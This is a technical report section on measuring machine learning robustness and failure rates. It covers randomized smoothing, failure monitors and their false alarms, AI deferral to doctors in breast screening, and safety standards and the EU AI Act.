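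Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 prompts to 90,000, whereas forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six. They suggest updating the forecast with prompts from real use, which would shorten the extrapolation and account for changes in what users ask. A developer could then see a gradual rise in risk before the first failure, but a failure triggered by a single rare phrase could still come without warning.

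## What does robustness evaluation say about failures?

Robustness evaluation measures how stable a model's answers are when its inputs change, not how often they are wrong. To turn a robustness measurement into a failure rate, a tester must also know the correct labels and how often each input and each change occurs in use.

### Three measures of robustness

A classifier gives input x the label h(x). The right label is y, and δ is a change to the input, such as a small adjustment to every pixel. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

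| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness | Can any change up to size γ alter the label? | Robust at x if h(x + δ) = h(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ |
| Loss of accuracy under corruption | How much accuracy does the model lose if a corruption c, such as blur, affects every test input? | (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − (1/n) Σ 1[h(c(xᵢ)) = yᵢ] |
| Probabilistic robustness | How likely is the label to survive a random change? | P(h(x + δ) = h(x)), with δ drawn from a specified distribution |

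The probability that a random change alters the label is one minus the probabilistic robustness. This probability can be tiny even when worst-case robustness is poor. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers. A change slightly longer than 0.1 alters the label if it points straight at the boundary, but a change of length 1 in a random direction alters it only about once in 70 million attempts, because almost all of the change runs parallel to the boundary.

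The appropriate measure depends on where the changes come from. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security, where an attacker looks for a harmful change, and probabilistic robustness to safety, where changes happen by chance. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, note that engineering guidelines similarly distinguish deliberate hazards from natural ones.

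Definitions of probabilistic robustness also differ in whether they count a consistent mistake as a failure. Zhao compares the model's label after the change with its original label, as in the table. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the correct label. If a classifier labels an image of a fox "dog" before and after every change, its probabilistic robustness for that image is 1 by Zhao's definition and 0 by *PRBench*'s.

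### Randomized smoothing

A tester can try many changes to an input, find none that alters the label, and still have missed one. Certification proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, which returns the label the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input.

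1. Make 100 copies of the image, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and record the original classifier's most common label.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies. From the share that receive this label, calculate a lower bound q on its probability, with 99.9% confidence.
3. If q is above 0.5, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q). Otherwise, withhold the answer. Φ⁻¹(q) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share q of a bell curve lies.

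With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(q) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier's label stays the same under every change shorter than 0.64, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, such a change could alter one value by about 163, or 100 values by about 16 each.

The proof is based on the least stable classifier consistent with q, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. For that classifier, a change of length d lowers the label's probability under noise to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A change of length 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, beyond which another label could become the most likely.

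More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

None of the three steps uses the correct label, so a wrong answer can receive a large certified radius. The 99.9% is the confidence that the radius is valid, not that the label is correct. *Certified accuracy*, the 49% in the ImageNet result, counts only correct answers, so the tester can calculate it only for labelled images. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates to measure how stable a wrong answer is. It defines the strength of an attacked image as the radius within which the smoothed classifier provably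 keeps giving the same wrong label.

### The probability that a random change alters the answer

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how likely a random change near an input is to alter the label. They define s as the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the original label, so the label changes when s reaches zero. The violation probability is

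P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] · p(x) dx

where p(x) describes how likely each changed input is. In their image tests, every change up to a fixed limit per pixel was equally likely. Since s also measures how close an input is to changing label, they could estimate very small probabilities by multilevel splitting.

They checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 requirements for the network's output over given ranges of inputs, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found a violation of all 172, typically in about three seconds per requirement. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per requirement and missed eight of the 172.

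Splitting stops once its estimate falls below a preset threshold, so an estimate of zero does not prove that no failures exist. Webb and colleagues warn that their measure may be unsuitable when an attacker chooses the inputs, since harmful changes may be too rare for random sampling to find.

Robustness to one size of change may not extend to another. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its probabilistic robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of this training.

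The result also depends on p(x), and real changes in lighting or focus do not resemble independent noise in each pixel. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution of changes is unknown.

### From cells to a failure rate

The violation probability describes the surroundings of one input. To estimate a failure rate for the whole system, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate the probability of a wrong label in each, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur in use:

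p = Σ P(cell) · P(wrong label | cell)

This is the earlier formula for the failure rate, with cells in place of single inputs. It lets the tester reuse each example's label for slightly changed versions of that example, since the correct label should stay the same.

Suppose there are two cells, and the tester runs 1,000 randomly chosen inputs from each.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs in use | 95% | 5% |
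| Inputs given the cell's most common label | 998 | 940 |
| Probability of a wrong label, if the most common label is right | 0.2% | 6% |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.19% | 0.30% |

The failure rate is 0.49%. A plain average of the two cells would give 3.1%, because it ignores how rarely cell B occurs. If there are only two possible labels and the most common one in cell B is wrong, the classifier is just as stable, but it is wrong on 94% of inputs in that cell and the failure rate rises to 4.89%. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure robustness to the right label, pointing out that a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input is perfectly robust.

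The method relies on several assumptions:

- Inputs with different right labels are far enough apart that each cell has only one right label.
- The collected data represent the operating distribution.
- All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
- In a cell with no labelled data, the classifier's most common answer is right.
- Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent.

The assumption about cells without labelled data can cause the method to miss the most serious failures. If the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the classifier does very badly in some regions.

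Their results suggest that this matters. The next table compares their estimates with the error rate on ordinary test data. The first three datasets consist of points on a square, and the "Siemens" dataset comes from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility.

| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
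| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

If the test data represent the operating distribution, the error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. On the sparse dataset, the cell method's estimate is about a tenth of the test error rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates on the first three datasets to robust classifiers, but hidden errors are also a plausible explanation, because sparse data leave more cells without labels and the gap is much smaller on the dense dataset.

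The published upper bounds also look too low. For the Siemens data, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would put the bound at about 0.9%. The published bound matches this formula only if the number labelled as the variance is really the standard deviation.

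### Why images are harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. Zhao and colleagues divided the square for the Siemens data into 62,500 cells. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into two parts would give about 10⁹²⁵ cells, and nearly all of them would contain no data.

They therefore compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise images as short lists of numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Each list had 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided the space of possible lists into cells and tested only the most common cells, by adding noise to images from each one. The added noise may explain why the estimates for images are higher than the test error rates. If images in use contain less noise than the tested ones, the estimate is too high.

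In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method by testing a random sample of small regions and weighting each result by the region's estimated frequency. They applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise objects such as pipes and gas canisters. In their safety analysis, a wrong label could lead the vehicle to plan a path too close to an object it was inspecting. Sampling makes the method practical, but the estimate depends on how well the compressed space represents the frequencies of real images.

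### Do more robust models fail less?

A more robust model fails less often in use if changed inputs are common enough for its gains on them to outweigh any drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers usually improve worst-case robustness through adversarial training. At each step, they search for the change to an input, within a set limit, that most increases the model's loss, then train the model on the changed input.

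Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and for the underwater vehicle. On CIFAR-10, however, the error rate on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. The estimated failure rate still fell because the estimate is based on noisy images. For a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81 (1 is perfect), and they concluded that this loss could make the system less reliable. They did not count failures in use for any of these systems.

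Suppose a standard model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and 40% of changed ones, while a robust model is wrong on 12% and 20%. If 10% of inputs in deployment are changed, the standard model fails on 8.5% of all inputs and the robust one on 12.8%. The robust model has the lower failure rate only if more than about 26% of inputs are changed.

More recent work has found the same trade-off on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training generally improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, but it reduced accuracy on unchanged inputs and widened the gap between performance on training and test data. Methods designed for random changes lost less accuracy and had a smaller gap, but improved worst-case robustness less. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to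 withstand most changes instead of all, which reduces the loss of accuracy. These comparisons measure accuracy and robustness separately, so an operator still has to estimate how often changed inputs occur.

### Do robust models rank their errors better?

Making a model more robust does not by itself make stability better at separating wrong answers from right ones. If training halves the chance that a random change alters each answer, every answer becomes more stable, but their order by stability stays the same.

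The certified radius could serve as a confidence score. For a fixed σ, it orders answers by q, the lower bound on how often the classifier gives the same label under noise. In the closest test of this idea, Kalita and Singh's stability score ranked errors on clean images less well than the top softmax probability. Their score used only six mild changes per image, so a score based on 100,000 noisy copies might do better.

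A poor ranking can also be robust. Of Shin and Kim's five networks, EfficientNet-B4 ranked errors worst on ordinary images, but its AUROC fell least when the images were altered.

One kind of stability does seem to help, since Zhu and colleagues' flat-minima training improved how well confidence ranks errors. But this training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, not its inputs, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either, because it covers accuracy, robustness and training time but not this ranking.

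### Inputs chosen to defeat a detector

Failure detectors can fail on inputs chosen to defeat them. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. They cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images.

A miss rate measured on ordinary failures therefore doesn't apply to an attacker. The monitor in the 100,000-input example misses 10% of ordinary errors, but an attacker would look for inputs that cause the errors it misses. Conformal guarantees don't cover inputs chosen this way either. Testers who expect attacks have to test the model and its monitor together against an attacker who knows about both.

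A valid smoothing certificate holds against an attacker as long as the change to the input is smaller than the certified radius. However, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to make a smoothed classifier abstain much more often, which could be a serious failure in a system that has to keep running.

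## What does each method add to the safety of a deployed system?

Failure prediction can stop a wrong output before it causes harm, and failure-rate estimation shows whether the remaining failures are rare enough to accept. Uncertainty estimation and robustness evaluation can help with both tasks, but neither measures failures directly.

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Decision it supports | How it can mislead |
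|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | Is this output wrong? | Labelled outputs, with enough failures among them to test the alarm | Whether to accept this output or take a safe action | It can miss failures that look like successes, and false alarms can far outnumber true ones |
| Uncertainty estimation | How widely do the plausible answers vary? | Several networks, or several passes through one; no recorded failures | Whether to collect more data, consult another sensor or act more cautiously | All the networks can agree on the same wrong answer |
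| Robustness evaluation | Does the answer survive a specified change to the input? | Test inputs and a description of the changes, plus labels to tell right answers from wrong ones | Which model to use where noise or attacks are likely | A wrong answer can be stable, and real changes can differ from the specified ones |
| Failure-rate estimation | How often does the system fail in use? | A labelled random sample from the operating distribution, or a simulator with realistic frequencies | Whether to deploy the system at all | The rate changes with the conditions of use, and the test can lack a rare kind of failure |

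An uncertainty estimate can become part of a monitor if the operator sets a threshold for raising an alarm. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) points out that safety engineers treat a fault as either present or absent, so a continuous uncertainty value is useful to them only for detecting faults. The paper also recommends listing faults separately. A missed pedestrian and a car mistaken for a pedestrian have different consequences, and a monitor may detect one better than the other.

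### A monitor for rare failures

In the 100,000-input example, the model failed on 1% of inputs. Suppose another system fails on only 1 in 10,000, and its monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows the results over 10 million inputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 499,950 | 9,499,050 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 500,850 | 9,499,150 | 10,000,000 |

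The monitor reduces silent failures from 1 in 10,000 inputs to 1 in 100,000, but only about 1 in 560 of its alarms signals an actual failure. If each input were a minute of driving, the driver would hear an alarm every 20 minutes on average, and a true alarm about every 186 hours.

By Chow's rule, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the loss from a response is less than about 1/560 of the loss from a failure. With the same monitor and a model that failed 100 times as often, that limit would rise to about 15%. At the original rate of 1 failure in 10,000 inputs, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.009%, without missing more failures, to make half the alarms true.

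### How much testing does the monitor need?

If a monitor catches all 29 failures that occur in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of failures. A monitor that misses 10% has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. If the system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, collecting 29 failures takes about 290,000 ordinary inputs. The tester has to check the system's output on every input against the right answer, because a missed failure raises no alarm.

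Testing the silent-failure rate directly takes about the same number of inputs. By the zero-failure bound, if 300,000 inputs produce no silent failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If the failure rate is p, showing that the miss rate is at most m takes about 3/m failures, and collecting those takes about 3/(m · p) inputs. Showing directly that the silent-failure rate is at most m · p also takes about 3/(m · p) inputs, which is why the two numbers are close.

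The direct test even gives a slightly lower upper bound from the same data. A tester who multiplies the two rates has to allow for uncertainty in both. With 29 failures in 290,000 inputs, the failure rate could be as high as about 1.4 in 10,000, so the product could be as high as 1.4 in 100,000. Counting silent failures in those inputs gives an upper bound of about 1.03 in 100,000.

A monitor can therefore let a system meet a target that the model alone would not, but the combined system still needs to be tested. The monitor's true miss rate also has to be much lower than the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 29 failures about 75% of the time.

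Searching for failures can greatly reduce the number of episodes the test needs. Using their predictor, Uesato and colleagues found a fall by the median simulated humanoid in 33 episodes instead of 110,000. At that rate, finding 29 falls would take about 1,000 episodes instead of 3.2 million. The test's result applies to ordinary use only if the monitor detects the same share of these failures as of those that occur in ordinary use.

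Suppose half of a car's failures come from glare and half from misleading shadows. The monitor misses 2% of the glare failures and 18% of the shadow failures, so its overall miss rate is 10%. If the search finds 29 failures, all from glare, the monitor has a 56% chance of catching every one, and the tester is likely to conclude wrongly that the miss rate is below 10%. The bias is worse if the tester searches with the monitor's own failure score, because the search favours failures that the monitor can detect.

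### Shared blind spots

The same inputs are often difficult for both a model and its monitor, so their errors are not independent. In the next example, fog makes the model more likely to fail and the monitor more likely to miss a failure.

| | Fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 1% | 99% |
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Miss rate | 60% | 2% |
| Failures in 10 million inputs | 500 | 495 |
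| Silent failures in 10 million inputs | 300 | 10 |

The monitor misses 310 of the 995 failures, or 31%. Someone who assumed independence might average the two miss rates, weighted by how common each kind of weather is, and get 2.6%. They would then expect only 26 silent failures, about a twelfth of the true number. If fog became twice as common, failures would rise by half, but silent failures would almost double.

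A second classifier used as a check can have the same problem. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called the double fault, the share of inputs that all the classifiers in a group get wrong. Measuring this on a representative sample avoids assuming that the classifiers fail independently, but a tiny share is as hard to measure here as in Butler and Finelli's aircraft software.

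A different sensor can reduce the overlap. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes one monitor that compares a labelled camera image with distances measured by laser, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the first one missed. These checks work for tasks that involve shape or position. A laser can show that an object is in the road, but it does little to help identify a traffic sign.

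A more independent monitor isn't always better, though. A monitor that uses only the input image may share fewer of the model's mistakes, but it has less information about which images the model is likely to get wrong. Ferreira and colleagues recommend such monitors mainly where the developer can clearly define the permitted conditions and the model is reliable within them.

### What should happen after an alarm?

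An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safer action available and enough time to take it. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors stop at raising the alarm. They describe several possible responses:

- **Switch to a simpler controller.** This works well if the simpler controller can do without the suspect model. For a car that relies on cameras, however, even a simple controller needs to know where the pedestrians are.
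- **Stop.** A robot arm can often stop safely, but a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash.
- **Hand over to a person.** This can be dangerous if the situation requires a fast reaction.
- **Repair the input or use a back-up.** The system might remove haze from an image, take a closer image with a sharper sensor, or switch to a spare camera.
- **Give a less specific answer.** If the model can't tell a car from a truck, "vehicle" may be enough for the planner.

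Whether a system should stop by itself or hand control to a person can depend on how much time is available. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Including the distance travelled before braking starts, it needs 90 metres if an automatic brake reacts in half a second, and 225 metres if a distracted driver takes five seconds to respond. An alarm raised 150 metres before an obstacle is therefore early enough for the automatic brake but too late for the driver.

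The action can also do harm, especially after a false alarm. Let m be the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. Let h₁ be the chance that a silent failure causes harm, h₂ the chance of harm after a true alarm, and h₃ the chance of harm after a false one. Then

harm per input = p · [m · h₁ + (1 − m) · h₂] + (1 − p) · a · h₃

Suppose the monitor in the 10-million-input example stops the car at every alarm, with h₁ = 10% and h₂ = 1%. The monitor reduces the number of accidents caused by the 1,000 failures from 100 to about 19, but it also makes the car stop needlessly 499,950 times. If more than about 1 in 6,200 of those needless stops causes an accident, the monitor causes more accidents than it prevents, even though it catches 90% of failures.

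A tester can't find these probabilities by checking the model's outputs alone. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, while missing a pedestrian can be fatal. Even a missed obstacle may be harmless at low speed and a long distance. They cite work in which simulation revealed safety violations that testing the model in isolation had not. They therefore recommend testing the monitor inside the whole system, and describe studies that replayed the same simulated drives with and without it. Comparing the two runs shows which accidents the monitor prevented and which of its interventions were unnecessary.

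In one study, a neural network with four different monitors controlled a taxiing aircraft, and the combined system prevented every departure from the runway in the experimental data. This result shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% only if the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway at least 29 times, in situations representative of real use.

### Deferring to doctors

The CoDoC system decides, for each medical image, whether to accept an AI model's diagnosis or leave the decision to doctors. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed it at Google and DeepMind and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC needs only the diagnostic model's confidence score, so a hospital can use it without access to the model's inner workings.

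Chow's rule withholds an answer if the chance of error is greater than a fixed cost. CoDoC also takes into account that doctors make mistakes, and that they may make more of them on some cases than on others. It learns from past cases with three pieces of information: the model's score, the doctors' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. For each score, it estimates the effect of deferring on sensitivity (the share of sick patients correctly identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). It then defers if

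λ · (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) · (change in specificity) > 0

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sensitivity.

Suppose the model recommends further tests for every woman whose score falls in a certain range. If doctors decided these cases instead, they would correctly clear 2% of all healthy women but miss 1% of all women with cancer. CoDoC defers to the doctors when λ = 0.5, because the gain outweighs the loss, but keeps the model's answer when λ = 0.8. Since cancers are rare in the data, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule.

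Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the breast-screening records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and another reader may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
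| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, the number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the readers' workload fell by two-thirds. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The larger figure may come from a different setting of the system.

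Most of CoDoC's benefit came from reducing unnecessary tests and work, not missed cancers. Its sensitivity was almost the same as with double reading, and about 32% of the cancers still went undetected, although some may not have been visible at screening. When CoDoC deferred to the first reader alone, it required far less work, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower than with double reading.

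Even when an alarm correctly identifies a difficult case, deferring it to a person doesn't help if that person is more likely than the system to get it wrong. In a test on tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved the specificity of three of five commercial AI products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve the other two. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a much more flexible deferral rule on the test cases themselves. This should have made the result unrealistically good, but the rule still gained almost nothing. Those two products were so much more accurate than the radiologists that no confidence score identified a group of patients for whom the radiologists did better.

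All these results come from simulations that combined the AI's answers with decisions that doctors had already made. Doctors might decide differently if they saw only the difficult cases or knew that an AI had referred those cases. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical, and Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of screening.

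### Evidence from screening in practice

The largest later study tested a method related to CoDoC, in which the AI classifies a mammogram only when it is confident that the image is normal or highly suspicious, and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* had simulated this method on past cases. That large study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), examined a version of it at 12 German sites, with data from more than 460,000 women.

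Radiologists could still read every image. The AI marked some examinations as normal and alerted the radiologist if they cleared an image it had rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women.

The study gives a rare count of what happened after alarms in real use. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 1 alert in 11 was true, far more than 1 in 560. The share may be higher, because the count leaves out any cancers among women whose alerts the radiologists rejected.

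The AI also had silent failures. In the group screened with its help, it marked 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where the AI classified the images but radiologists didn't see the result, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations, or 23 per 100,000. The "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful, but the difference could also be due to chance or to which examinations they chose to read with the AI.

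The study's main weakness is that radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't remove. Of the extra cancers detected, about 0.6 per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and does not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

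A threshold that works on old data can also fail in a new setting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. The AI was an independent reader, not part of a deferral system. With a threshold based on mammograms from 2016, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers chose to call back 3.8% and 5.3%.

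The AI still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 for separating breasts with cancer from those without. Only the threshold was wrong, and after Kelly and colleagues changed it, the call-back rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used 10,000 local cases from each centre to set the threshold before the test began. A hospital that installs a monitor needs similar local data, and has to repeat the check when its equipment or patients change.

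### What do standards and law require?

Safety rules generally require developers to justify the remaining risk, but they don't set a single maximum failure rate or miss rate for all machine learning models. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for the share of faults that a safety mechanism detects. For a monitor, this is one minus the miss rate. But the standard was written for malfunctions such as a broken circuit. Mohseni and colleagues explain that it doesn't cover a system that works as designed but interprets its surroundings incorrectly.

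ISO 21448, which replaced an interim version in June 2022, covers that gap for road vehicles. It requires developers to look for hazardous situations, known and unknown, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers have to define the acceptable level of risk and how much testing will show they have met it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in vehicles. It calls for a structured safety argument backed by evidence, and covers training data, testing and monitoring after release.

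The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system may operate and consider whether it needs an extra layer of protection, such as monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional back-up. The guidance is not binding law, and EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. Existing limits for aircraft systems, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, still apply.

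The EU AI Act of 2024 sets legal duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people override the system or stop it in a safe state, and helps them stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws.

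These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
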